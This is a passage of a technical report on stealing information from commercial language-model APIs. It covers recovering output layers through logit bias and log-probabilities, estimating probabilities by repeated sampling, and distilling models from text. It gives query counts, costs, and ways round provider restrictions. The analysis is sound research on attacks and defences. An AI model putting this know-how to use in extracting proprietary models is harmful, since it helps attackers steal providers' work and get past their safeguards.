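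Real logits are not spread evenly over a range of 100. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the same calculation would give a minimum of about 2.6 queries. They are also not independent, because they all come from one short hidden vector. The bound therefore applies best early in an attack, before the extractor knows the space that contains the model's outputs. Krystof Mitka (2024), in a bachelor's thesis with the same title as the paper by Carlini and colleagues, derived further lower bounds for such attacks and presented an attack that he describes as improving on the best earlier method.

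### How much the higher price deters

Carlini and colleagues estimated that access to both logit bias and log-probabilities makes the attack about ten times cheaper. The query counts differ by a factor of about 15. Finding a hidden dimension of 2,048 takes about 15.5 million queries with logit bias alone, compared with 1 million with both features. Recovering the whole output layer for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 760 million queries instead of 51 million, or about nine days at 1,000 queries a second.

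The difference in cost may be greater for chat models, which add extra tokens to every request. Making gpt-3.5-turbo repeat one word spread that overhead over many output tokens and cut usage to about 0.27 tokens per logit. This doesn't work in the bias-only attack, where the measurement is the word the model writes. The extractor can't choose that word in advance, so each later step follows a different text. A one-token answer uses nine tokens with the overhead. At 3.7 queries per logit, that is 33 tokens per logit, over 100 times as many. An attack that cost $800 could then cost nearly $100,000, which would deter a curious researcher but perhaps not a competitor who badly wanted the result.

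The attack also becomes less precise if the same request sometimes gives slightly different logits. The answers become unreliable once the search is close to the right bias, and an early mistake can send the search into the wrong half of the range. If the API doesn't allow a temperature of 0, the token with the highest logit appears only some of the time, so the extractor has to repeat each query.

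Limiting the size of the bias would also help. If the limit were 5 in either direction, the extractor could raise a token's logit by 5 and lower those of the most likely tokens by 5, but still couldn't bring a token to the top if it started more than 10 below. Such a token has less than 1/22,000 of the top token's probability, and much of a large vocabulary may be that unlikely. A bias of 5 wouldn't reliably ban a word, though, so a provider would probably have to offer a ban list too. The limit would also be useless if the API returned log-probabilities computed after the bias, since the attack that uses them needs a bias of only −1.

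Carlini and colleagues also considered limiting the number of biased requests for each prompt. Protecting any dimension of 2,048 or more against an extractor who sees five log-probabilities per answer would require a limit of about 410 requests. With that many requests, an extractor using the bias alone would get only about 110 logits. The limit has to be the same for every model, because one based on a model's true dimension would reveal it. The provider would also have to record every customer's prompts and compare them across accounts, since an extractor could open several, and this raises privacy problems. Software that looks for suspicious patterns of queries has similar difficulties, and attackers have often found ways around it.

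### What customers use logit bias for

The simplest use of logit bias is to control which words can appear. OpenAI's reference page for its chat API, *Create chat completion*, suggests that a bias of 100 on a token should make the model choose only that token, while −100 should ban it. A developer who wants a yes-or-no answer can raise the bias on the tokens for "Yes" and "No", and a publisher can keep a certain word out of its chatbot's replies.

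Smaller values steer the model without determining its answer. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds relative to every other token by e, or 2.72. In OpenAI's headline example, where "Sports" had a probability of 1.39%, a bias of 1 would raise it to 3.69%. Researchers have used the same idea to steer the style or topic of a text. They use a second, smaller program to estimate which next words are likely to lead to the kind of text they want, and raise the logits of those words accordingly.

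Logit bias can also imitate fine-tuning on a model whose weights the customer can't change. The customer fine-tunes a small open model and compares its logits before and after. If fine-tuning raised one token's logit from 2 to 3.5, the customer adds 1.5 to that token's logit in the large model. The method works well when every logit is available, but it is awkward through an API. The right adjustments change with each token, while a request applies the same bias to the whole reply, so the customer has to request one token at a time. Each request can also adjust only 300 candidate tokens.

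Newer features cover some uses of logit bias. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* describes how developers can supply a grammar, a set of formal rules for valid text, that the model's input to a tool will follow. The API can also hold answers to a fixed data format. Both constrain output as a strong bias would, without offering an adjustable number that an extractor could use to measure the gap between tokens' scores. They can't make a word slightly more likely, so they don't replace logit bias for steering or imitating fine-tuning.

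### How the APIs changed

In 2023, OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with echo, a setting that made the API return the prompt along with the answer. Together, the two settings gave scores for every position in the prompt, so one request with a long prompt could measure the model's output after hundreds of different prefixes. Customers could still use either setting alone.

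Carlini and colleagues say they first thought of the output-layer attack in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They built a test version in November and informed the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the standard 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers describe both changes as limits on using logit bias and log-probabilities together. Anthropic wasn't vulnerable, because it had never offered logit bias.

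Later changes mostly affected log-probabilities. Google was slow to make them widely available for Gemini. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on its developer forum, one user reported reaching a daily limit after three requests, and another reported that four Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 models returned an error because they didn't support the feature. According to *Vertex AI Gemini logprobs support*, by a developer who posts as rodrigomalara, log-probabilities became generally available on Google's cloud platform on 9 June 2025, with 1 to 20 alternatives per token.

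Google later dropped log-probabilities from its newest models. In 2026, a customer reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that log-probability requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had started failing that day. J_Kvt got none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash but could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's newer Interactions API also has no fields for requesting them, as another developer moving a program to it reported in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

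OpenAI's restrictions on log-probabilities depend on reasoning, the text that a model writes for itself before it answers. GPT-5, from August 2025, rejected requests for log-probabilities. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, from November and December, accepted them only with reasoning turned off. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user tested gpt-5-chat-latest, a chat version of GPT-5. It refused log-probabilities but accepted logit bias and a temperature setting, which are all the bias-only attack requires, at least in principle.

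Developers sometimes had trouble telling whether log-probabilities were missing by policy or because of a fault. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one tester got up to five alternatives per token from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when asked for more than one. Another tester later got 20 from GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. When OpenAI refuses on purpose, the error message is "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", with no reason given.

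Some access has ended because OpenAI has shut down the models. It scheduled gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, one of the two models whose hidden dimension the researchers agreed not to publish, to shut down on 28 September 2026. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and the remaining GPT-3.5 Turbo models were due to follow on 23 October. GPT-4.1 and most versions of GPT-4o had no shutdown date, which leaves them as OpenAI's main non-reasoning models.

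### What providers return in late 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 family still provides log-probabilities only when reasoning is off. Customers can turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's guide doesn't list logit bias among the settings to remove when reasoning is on. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, did list logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models in its 2025 documentation, along with log-probabilities and temperature. Weights & Biases, which sells AI development tools, accepts all three log-probability and bias settings in its chat API.

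| Provider and models | Log-probabilities | Largest k | Logit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | yes | 20 | −100 to 100 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | only with reasoning off | 5 and 1 in users' tests | – |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off | 20, but may vary by model | not listed as unsupported |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | no | none | not listed as unsupported |
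| Microsoft Azure: OpenAI's reasoning models (2025) | no | none | no |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 20 | – |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash | no, in users' tests | none | – |
| Anthropic: Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | ignored | none | ignored |
| Weights & Biases: chat API | yes | – | yes |

Even a reasoning model that accepts a logit bias is a poor target for the attacks described here. The model generates new hidden reasoning for each request, and its answer depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt. Two requests with the same prompt therefore measure logits in different contexts, so a search that compares them no longer works. An extractor would need to make the reasoning identical every time, or so short that it hardly affects the answer.

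A company that hosts open-weight models has less reason to restrict logit bias or log-probabilities. Anyone can download those models and read every logit directly, so an extractor gains nothing by reconstructing the output layer through the API. The exception is a customer's private fine-tuned version, whose weights aren't public. If the host returns log-probabilities computed after logit bias is applied, the attack that worked on OpenAI's models in 2024 would work on that version too.

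## Estimating token probabilities by repeated sampling

When an API samples its answers at random, a customer can estimate their probabilities by asking the same question many times. If a model answers "yes" in 300 of 1,000 runs, the probability of "yes" is about 30%. The method needs neither logit bias nor log-probabilities, so a provider can prevent it only by always returning the most likely answer. Otherwise, the obstacle is the cost of the queries, which is small for likely tokens and grows quickly for unlikely ones.

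### How many samples it takes

If a token appears c times in n independent samples, the estimate of its probability p and the standard error of that estimate are

$$\hat p=\frac{c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time. To place a probability of 0.3 within 0.01 at that confidence, the customer needs

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\times 0.3\times 0.7}{0.01^2}\approx 8{,}100$$

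samples. Halving the error takes four times as many.

An estimate with an error of 0.01 is useless for a token with a probability of 0.0001. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the probability, or 0.00001, takes about a million samples, in which the token appears about 100 times. For any rare token with probability p, a 10% standard error takes about 100 appearances, and so about 100/p samples.

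Many tokens will never appear in the samples. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) gives the chance of missing a token with probability p in n samples as (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a customer who never sees a token can be 95% confident that its probability is below 3/n. After 8,100 samples, that limit is about one in 2,700. A single set of samples can be used to estimate the probabilities of all the likely tokens, but it gives almost no information about the rest of a 100,000-token vocabulary.

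For *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), researchers wanted to know how models spread their probability over the numbers from 0 to 100. They settled for one answer per question because they judged that estimating this by sampling would take thousands of requests.

### What the samples cost

OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.1 Terra at ten times those prices. Both models return log-probabilities when reasoning is off, so a customer can compare the two methods on the same model. The table assumes a 100-token prompt and a one-token answer.

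| Purchase | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| One call with log-probabilities | $0.00001 | $0.0001 |
| 8,100 samples, one per request | $0.09 | $0.85 |
| 8,100 samples, 100 per request | $0.005 | $0.05 |
| 1 million samples, one per request | $10.50 | $105 |
| 1 million samples, 100 per request | $0.60 | $6.00 |

Repeated sampling costs thousands of times as much as one call that returns log-probabilities, but estimating the probability of a likely token this way still costs under a dollar. The single call often omits a token with a probability of 0.0001, because it lists only the top 20.

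With one-token answers, about 95% of the money is spent on resending the prompt. Some APIs return several completions per request and charge for the prompt only once, which explains the lower prices in the table. OpenAI's reasoning models have often not accepted such requests.

Prompt caching, where the provider stores its processing of a prompt and charges less to reuse it, makes repeated sampling cheaper when the prompt is long. With a 2,000-token prompt, 8,100 separate samples from Luna cost $1.62 at the full price and about $0.17 with caching. The discount is larger on some expensive models. OpenAI charges a twentieth of the normal input price for cached tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra. The model still draws a new answer each time, whereas a service that returned stored answers would give the customer no new information.

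### Raising the temperature

A customer can make rare tokens appear more often by raising the temperature T, which divides every logit before softmax:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities then equals the gap between their logits divided by T, so multiplying it by T recovers the gap. In the four-token model from the section on the output layer, D and B have probabilities of 65.7% and 1.2%. At a temperature of 2, these become 47.4% and 6.4%. The logarithm of their ratio is 2, and doubling it gives the logit gap of 4.

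The correction also doubles the error, so measuring B's gap takes only about 16% fewer samples. The method works better for rarer tokens. A token 10,000 times less likely than the top one becomes only 100 times less likely at a temperature of 2. Measuring the gap then takes about 1/25 as many samples, provided the top token keeps most of the probability.

Raising the temperature may not help when the vocabulary is large. Suppose 100,000 other tokens are each a millionth as likely as the top token, so that together they are a tenth as likely. At a temperature of 2, each is a thousandth as likely as the top token, and together they are 100 times as likely. Nearly every sample is then one of these tokens, the token of interest is no more common than before, and correcting for the temperature still doubles the error.

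Top-k sampling, which lets the model choose only among its k likeliest tokens, can keep those tokens out. Carlini and colleagues warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings could leak logits for similar reasons. Providers have since withdrawn many of these settings. OpenAI's GPT-6 models accept a temperature only when reasoning is off. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, the model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests to many providers, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any non-default temperature or top-p.

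### Cut-offs that remove the tail

Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, discards the rest and rescales what remains. With a share of 95%, the four-token model keeps D, C and A, which together have 98.8% of the probability. D's measured probability rises from 65.7% to 66.5%, and B never appears. After 8,100 samples, a customer using the 3/n limit would conclude that B's probability is below 0.04%, although the model gives it 1.2%.

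A fixed top-k hides even more. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) notes that Qwen's developers recommend sampling from the top 20 of its 151,643 tokens. Repeated sampling at that setting can never reveal more tokens than a top-20 list would.

A customer can at least detect a hidden cut-off. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) used prompts that should return a known distribution over 10 to 40 words, and generated the next word 5,000 times per trial. If the least likely words never appear, their total expected probability can be used to estimate the top-p setting.

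### When identical requests differ

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* attributes the variation in log-probabilities between identical requests to the other requests in the same batch and to differences in hardware and software. Repeated sampling estimates a token's average probability over these variations. If the variations are independent between requests, the standard error formula still holds.

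Correlation between answers is a bigger problem. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) notes that shared randomness or caching can cause it, which increases the variance. If every pair of n samples has correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. A correlation of only 0.001 makes the variance of 8,100 samples about nine times as large, and it keeps the standard error for a probability of 0.3 above about 0.014, however many samples the customer buys. Several completions from one request probably share the same small variation in the logits, so the cheapest samples may also be the most correlated.

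The same paper considers how to divide a fixed budget between prompts and repeats when the aim is an average over many prompts. For its measure of self-consistency, the number of prompts and the number of repeats per prompt should both grow with the square root of the budget, so both should double when the budget quadruples.

### Reasoning and longer answers

When a model reasons before it answers, the log-probability of the answer depends on that reasoning. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes this as distorting the probability the researcher wanted. Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning texts lead to "yes" and 40% to "no", and the model then assigns 99% probability to whichever answer it reached. A single call would return that 99%. Counting the answers over many runs would give about 60% for "yes", which is how often a customer will receive that answer.

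Sampling is therefore the better method for this question, though it does not estimate what the model would have answered without reasoning. It also costs much more. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, reasoning is always on for these models, and they cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With a 100-token prompt and 200 tokens of reasoning per answer, 8,100 samples would cost about $90 and a million about $11,000.

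Answers that span several tokens cause a similar difficulty. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that APIs return log-probabilities only for the sequence the model chose, not for alternative sequences. A customer who samples repeatedly can count whole answers, however many tokens each has.

Counting how often a model produces a particular long text is a poor way to estimate the text's probability, because the model will almost never produce it word for word. The usual solution is to supply the text up to each word, sample the next word many times, and add up the logarithms of the estimated probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) does this for models without log-probabilities, to judge whether a given model wrote a text. A word with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 samples, and estimates of zero need some correction because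 the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

### Tests against the true values

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, compared token probabilities estimated by sampling with the true ones on OLMo-7B, an open model. They gave the model the first 16 tokens of each of 3 million passages from its training data and sampled the next token. The rank correlation between the estimated and true log-probabilities, which is 1 when both put the passages in the same order, was 0.71 with one sample, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16. The 0.71 is surprisingly high, because one sample can only give an estimate of 0 or 1. It probably reflects how often a model is nearly certain about the next token, or nearly certain that it isn't a particular one.

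One test of whether a model derives from another relies on models remembering recently seen training text better. With true log-probabilities, the test would cost an estimated $179 on GPT-4.1 mini. On OLMo-7B, a single sample per passage was enough to detect that one model derived from another (p = 0.00016), because the errors largely cancelled over 3 million passages. Four samples gave a stronger result than 16 (p = 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ against 6.4 × 10⁻⁶), so extra precision didn't help beyond a few samples.

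Deciding whether one short text was in a model's training data is a harder test. In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) sampled each next word 100 times on several open models. The table gives the AUC for Pythia-6.9B, which is the chance in per cent that a training text scores higher than an unseen one, so guessing gives 50. The first two columns use only the text's average log-probability. The other two compare that value with and without other passages placed before the text.

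| Text length in tokens | True log-probabilities | Sampled counts | Best method with true values | Best method with samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 63.5 | 59.9 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| 64 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 89.8 | 86.5 |
| 128 | 65.2 | 65.1 | 87.4 | 84.7 |

The losses are small, although the comparison isn't exact because the samples are counted in words and the log-probabilities are for tokens. The best sampling method also gives partial credit to words with similar meanings, which reduces the number of zeros. On another model, LLaMA-13B, the best sampling method fell much further behind, scoring 67.4 against 91.3 on the longest texts.

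The sampling method's average score on the 32-token texts fell from 84.5 with 100 samples per word to 80.9 with 50 and 68.3 with 10. Niu and colleagues used only 10 when they tested commercial models, to limit the cost. Even so, a benchmark of about 240 short texts took roughly 240,000 requests per model and cost $267 for GPT-5-Chat, $241 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scores were 91.0, 66.3 and 78.2, respectively. Nobody outside those companies can check how close the estimates came to the true probabilities.

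*Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) found that a modest number of samples can be enough when the estimates are used as inputs to a statistical model. Its method was to ask a language model yes-or-no questions after it gave an answer, then use the probabilities of "yes" to predict the language model's performance. Predictions from sampled estimates were about as good as those from the true probabilities.

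### Where sampling can replace log-probabilities

Sampling is a practical substitute when the customer needs the probability of a likely answer, a rough ranking, or an average over many texts. The same estimates can serve as confidence scores for calibration. An extractor who trains a student model on sampled text doesn't need to estimate probabilities.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* calculated that checking hourly whether the provider had changed GPT-4.1 would cost $0.14 a year with log-probabilities and $146 with an established test on sampled text. The log-probability test also detected small changes more reliably, with an AUC of 91.5 against 67.0.

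Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, narrowed this gap by looking for prompts that leave two tokens tied as the most likely next token. At a low temperature, a tie is very sensitive to small changes. If an update shifts the gap between the two logits by 0.1, the favoured token's share rises from 50% to 52.5% at a temperature of 1, but to 73% at a temperature of 0.1. A few dozen one-token answers can reveal the second shift. They found such prompts easily for most of the APIs they tested. Their method cost a thirtieth as much as existing ones and performed about as well as the best tests that use log-probabilities.

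Sampling is an impractical substitute for log-probabilities when recovering a language model's output layer. An extractor needs 100 million samples to estimate a one-in-a-million token probability to within 10%. A model with a hidden dimension of 2,048 requires at least 2,048 prompts, or about 200 billion samples in total. With ten-token prompts at GPT-6 Luna's prices, these would cost about $300,000 and give logits accurate to only about three binary places. Each further binary place requires four times as many samples, whereas a binary search with logit bias needs only one more query. Matching the 18 binary places of the best bias-only attack would take several hundred million times as many samples.

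Repeated sampling would be cheaper with prompts that make thousands of next tokens about equally likely, and estimating a model's hidden dimension takes less precision than recovering its weights. NightVision used such prompts and had exact log-probabilities for the sampled tokens, but its estimates of the hidden dimension were still imprecise. An attacker who also had to estimate the log-probabilities would probably do worse.

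## What log-probabilities add to distillation from sampled text

Text sampled from a teacher model gives a student, on average, the same training signal as the teacher's probabilities, but with more noise. Withholding log-probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it. In experiments that add the teacher's scores to the same text, students have usually gained three points or less on standard tests.

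### Matching probabilities and predicting tokens

At one position in a text, let p_i be the teacher's probability for token i and q_i the student's. An extractor who has the full distribution can minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

$$L_{\text{soft}}=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

An extractor who has only text sees the one token a that the teacher drew, and minimises

$$L_{\text{text}}=-\ln q_a$$

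As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text. The teacher draws token i with probability p_i, so the average of this loss over many draws is

$$\sum_i p_i(-\ln q_i)=L_{\text{soft}}+H(p), \qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

H(p), the teacher's entropy, measures how widely the teacher spreads its probability. It doesn't depend on the student, so both losses are lowest when q equals p. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) states this equivalence, and *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gradients also agree on average.

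Suppose a text begins "The film was", and the teacher gives "good" 70%, "great" 20% and "long" 10%. The student gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Training pushes each of the student's logits in proportion to the target minus the student's probability:

| Training target | How often | Loss | Push on "good" | Push on "great" | Push on "long" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher drew "good" | 70% | 0.693 | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
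| Teacher drew "great" | 20% | 1.204 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| Teacher drew "long" | 10% | 1.609 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Average over draws | – | 0.887 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Teacher's probabilities | always | 0.085 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The last two rows give the same pushes, and their losses differ by the teacher's entropy, 0.802. But single draws are noisy, and in 30% of them training pushes "good" in the wrong direction. The standard deviation of that push is 0.46, more than twice its average, and it would take about 525 draws to reduce the standard error to 0.02. A student usually sees each position only once, so it has to average out the noise over many similar positions.

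The noise shrinks as the teacher becomes more certain. If the teacher gives one token 99%, the standard deviation falls to 0.10, and the full distribution adds little information beyond the sampled token. This would explain why, in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), training a language model from scratch with a teacher's probabilities helped most on tokens that were hard to predict.

The equivalence assumes that the API samples from the teacher's real distribution, so a student trained on text that passed through a top-p cut-off learns the truncated distribution. It also holds only on average, and Wang and colleagues warn that with finite data and a small student the two losses can produce different models. Soft targets are often computed at a raised temperature, which gives more weight to the less likely tokens. A student that matched the softened distribution perfectly would match the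 original too, but one too small to do so would approximate the teacher differently depending on which distribution it was trained on.

### What a text-only API rules out

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised soft targets in 2015. A year later, according to *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), Kim and Rush introduced sequence-level distillation, in which the student learns to reproduce complete outputs written by the teacher. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) traces the current practice of training on a teacher's long reasoning texts to Kim and Rush's work. DeepSeek used this approach for its R1 models.

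A student trained this way sees only the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including its own mistakes. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality exposure bias. On-policy distillation, which Agarwal and colleagues studied in 2024, reduces it by having the student write the text and the teacher score it. For each token a that the student writes, a common version gives the reward

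$$r=\ln p_a-\ln q_a$$

If the student wrote "long" in the example, the reward would be ln 0.1 − ln 0.2 = −0.69, and training would make the word less likely. The reward for "good" would be +0.34. According to Zhao and colleagues, the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all used on-policy distillation.

An API that returns only text rules out both soft targets and this reward, because the teacher's answer doesn't give the probability of a word the student chose. *SODA* (2026) makes this point about on-policy distillation, and *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes that many closed APIs don't expose the scores that soft targets need. Sequence-level distillation still works with text alone.

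Top-20 log-probabilities make on-policy scoring possible but awkward, because they cover the tokens the teacher writes rather than the student's. Since OpenAI stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with echo, a customer has had to send each prefix of the student's text as a separate prompt. Scoring a 500-token answer would take 500 requests and about 125,000 input tokens, plus the question each time, and some of the student's tokens would fall outside the top 20.

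Zhao and colleagues measured the gains from on-policy distillation by training Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics with teachers of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Every student received the teacher's full distributions. Students that learned on their own text scored 1.8 points higher on average than students that learned on the teacher's text, and 3.55 points higher when the training texts ran to 4,096 tokens. The log-ratio reward beat matching the teacher's distribution by another 2.45 points. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, that advantage reversed during later reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. On a set of 500 problems, a student trained on the log-ratio reward fell from about 45% to 36%, while a student trained to match the distribution rose from 40% to 45%.

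Researchers have also built on-policy methods that need only text. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes two. In one, the teacher grades the student's answers in words, which takes many queries. The other, from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), trains a critic model alongside the student to compare the student's answers with the teacher's, and uses the critic's judgments as rewards. The teacher's answers can be reused throughout training, so the extractor doesn't have to keep querying the teacher.

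*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) goes further, with a method built on rubrics, or lists of grading criteria. Its experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B as the teacher and Qwen3-4B as the student, and averaged the results over four hard tests, including contest mathematics and graduate-level science questions:

| Method | What the extractor gets from the teacher | Average score |
|---|---|---|
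| Student before distillation | – | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning on fixed answers | Text | 17.3% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | Logits | 32.8% |
| A newer on-policy method | Logits | 35.3% |
| On-policy training with rubrics | Text | 45.9% |
| Teacher | – | 56.5% |

The large gap between the first two distillation rows may not come from logits alone, because the logit method also trained on the student's own answers. The rubric method trained on the student's answers without logits and did 10 points better than any method that used logits. This is the paper's own method, so its designers may have tuned it more carefully than the alternatives. Still, a text-only API evidently doesn't limit an extractor to copying fixed answers.

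### A small mathematics model and its students

The experiment by Nie and colleagues shows text beating scores by an even wider margin, but it also changed two things at once. Fine-tuning on 7,473 worked problems had raised the teacher's score from 4.0% to 44.6%, and the table shows what share of that gain each student recovered. The scores are averages over three training runs, tested on 500 problems:

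| Teacher's signal | Training text | Score | Share of added skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wikipedia | 7.4% | 8% |
| Top-k scores, best of three methods | Wikipedia | 15.3% | 28% |
| Full logits | Wikipedia | 10.2% | 15% |
| Top-k scores | Mathematics questions | 8.8% | 12% |
| Full logits | Mathematics questions | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 written solutions | Mathematics questions and solutions | 43.0% | 96% |
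| Written solutions and logits | The same, plus Wikipedia | 45.7% | 103% |

The student trained on top-k scores for mathematics questions recovered 12% of the skill, while a student trained on Wikipedia text without a teacher recovered 8%. The top-k student's result had a standard deviation of over 3 points between runs, so the top-k scores may have added nothing. On Wikipedia text, the best top-k student did better than the student trained on full logits, even though its probabilities were further from the teacher's than those of the student without a teacher. Nie and colleagues suggest that top-k training preserved the teacher's most likely token while distorting the rest of the distribution.

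The results were closer on code. The teacher passed 29.0% of 200 short programming tasks, up from 2.0% before fine-tuning. Students recovered 46% of that gain from top-k scores, 44% from full logits and 100% from the teacher's written programs. The standard deviations were between 4 and 8 points, so the top-k and full-logit results are effectively equal. Nie and colleagues think mathematics depends more than code on seeing each step of a solution.

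The students trained on scores never saw those steps. Their scores came from positions inside the questions, where the teacher was predicting the next word of the problem. Only the last position showed how the teacher would begin an answer. The gap between 56% and 96% could therefore come from the kind of signal, the kind of data, or both, so it doesn't show that text carries more information than logits at the same positions.

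This also explains how a student could match the teacher's probabilities almost perfectly and still solve far fewer problems. Nie and colleagues measured the match on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuning the teacher on mathematics probably changed its probabilities much less on that text than on worked solutions.

A fair test would train two students on the same 2,000 solutions and give one of them the teacher's log-probabilities for every token. The run that combined text and logits comes closest, but it also used Wikipedia text, which the text-only run didn't. Its lead of 2.7 points is small for a test of 500 problems, where a score near 45% has a standard error of about 2 points. The text-only student had also already recovered 96% of the skill, so there was almost no room for the logits to improve on it.

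The setting was unusually favourable to extraction from scores, because the student had the same architecture and starting weights as the teacher. In a further test, Nie and colleagues paired a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher with a 0.6-billion-parameter student, using Wikipedia text. Training on top-k scores left the student no closer to the teacher's distribution than training without a teacher. Training on full logits reduced the divergence only from 0.559 to 0.512.

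### The same text with and without scores

Wang and colleagues come much closer to a fair test. They trained student models on teacher-generated text to predict the teacher's tokens, to match its full distribution at each position, or to do a mixture of both. The table averages several tests for each pair of models, and the scores for general reasoning and mathematics are also averages over five runs.

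| Teacher and student | Task | Text only | Full distributions | Best mixture | Gain of mixture over text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B to 1B | General reasoning | 16.4 | 23.3 | 26.3 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 3B | General reasoning | 52.5 | 51.9 | 55.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B to 1.5B | Mathematics | 52.4 | 53.5 | 55.7 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B to 1.3B | Code | 44.7 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 3.2 |

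Replacing the teacher's tokens with its full distributions changed the score by −0.6 to +2.1 points for three of the four pairs. In the fourth, the Llama student gained almost 7 points. Before distillation, that student averaged about 20% on a four-choice test, below the 25% expected from guessing, and its results varied widely between runs. Some of its gain may therefore come from learning how to answer the questions at all.

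The mixture did best for every pair. Part of its lead may come from tuning, since Wang and colleagues tried several ways of mixing the losses. A simple fixed mixture beat text alone by 1.1 points for the Qwen student and 7.8 for the Llama student. Text alone raised the Qwen student's average from 44.4 to 52.5, far more than either mixture added.

Wang and colleagues explain the mixture's success by dividing positions in a text into two kinds. At some positions, such as a plus sign in a calculation, a wrong token ruins what follows, and training on the sampled token makes the student commit to one choice. At others, such as the choice between "excellent" and "great", several tokens would do, and training on the full distribution keeps the student's choices varied. In their measurements, adding the sampled tokens made the student match the teacher slightly worse on text the teacher generated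 but better on text the student generated.

The extractor in these experiments had the full distribution, which no API mentioned here returns. *Sparse Logit Sampling*, a paper from Samsung, tested shorter lists. In it, Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, trained a new model of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, with Llama-3-8B as the teacher:

| Signal at each position | Score on language tasks | Score after instruction tuning |
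|---|---|---|
| The page's next token only | 55.6 | 54.5 |
| Teacher's top 12 probabilities | 56.6 | 57.7 |
| Teacher's top 50 probabilities | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| About 12 different tokens sampled from the teacher | 57.5 | 59.4 |
| Teacher's full distribution | 57.5 | 58.4 |

The full distribution added 1.9 points before instruction tuning and 3.9 after it. The baseline differs from distillation on sampled text because its tokens come from web pages written by people, not from the teacher's distribution.

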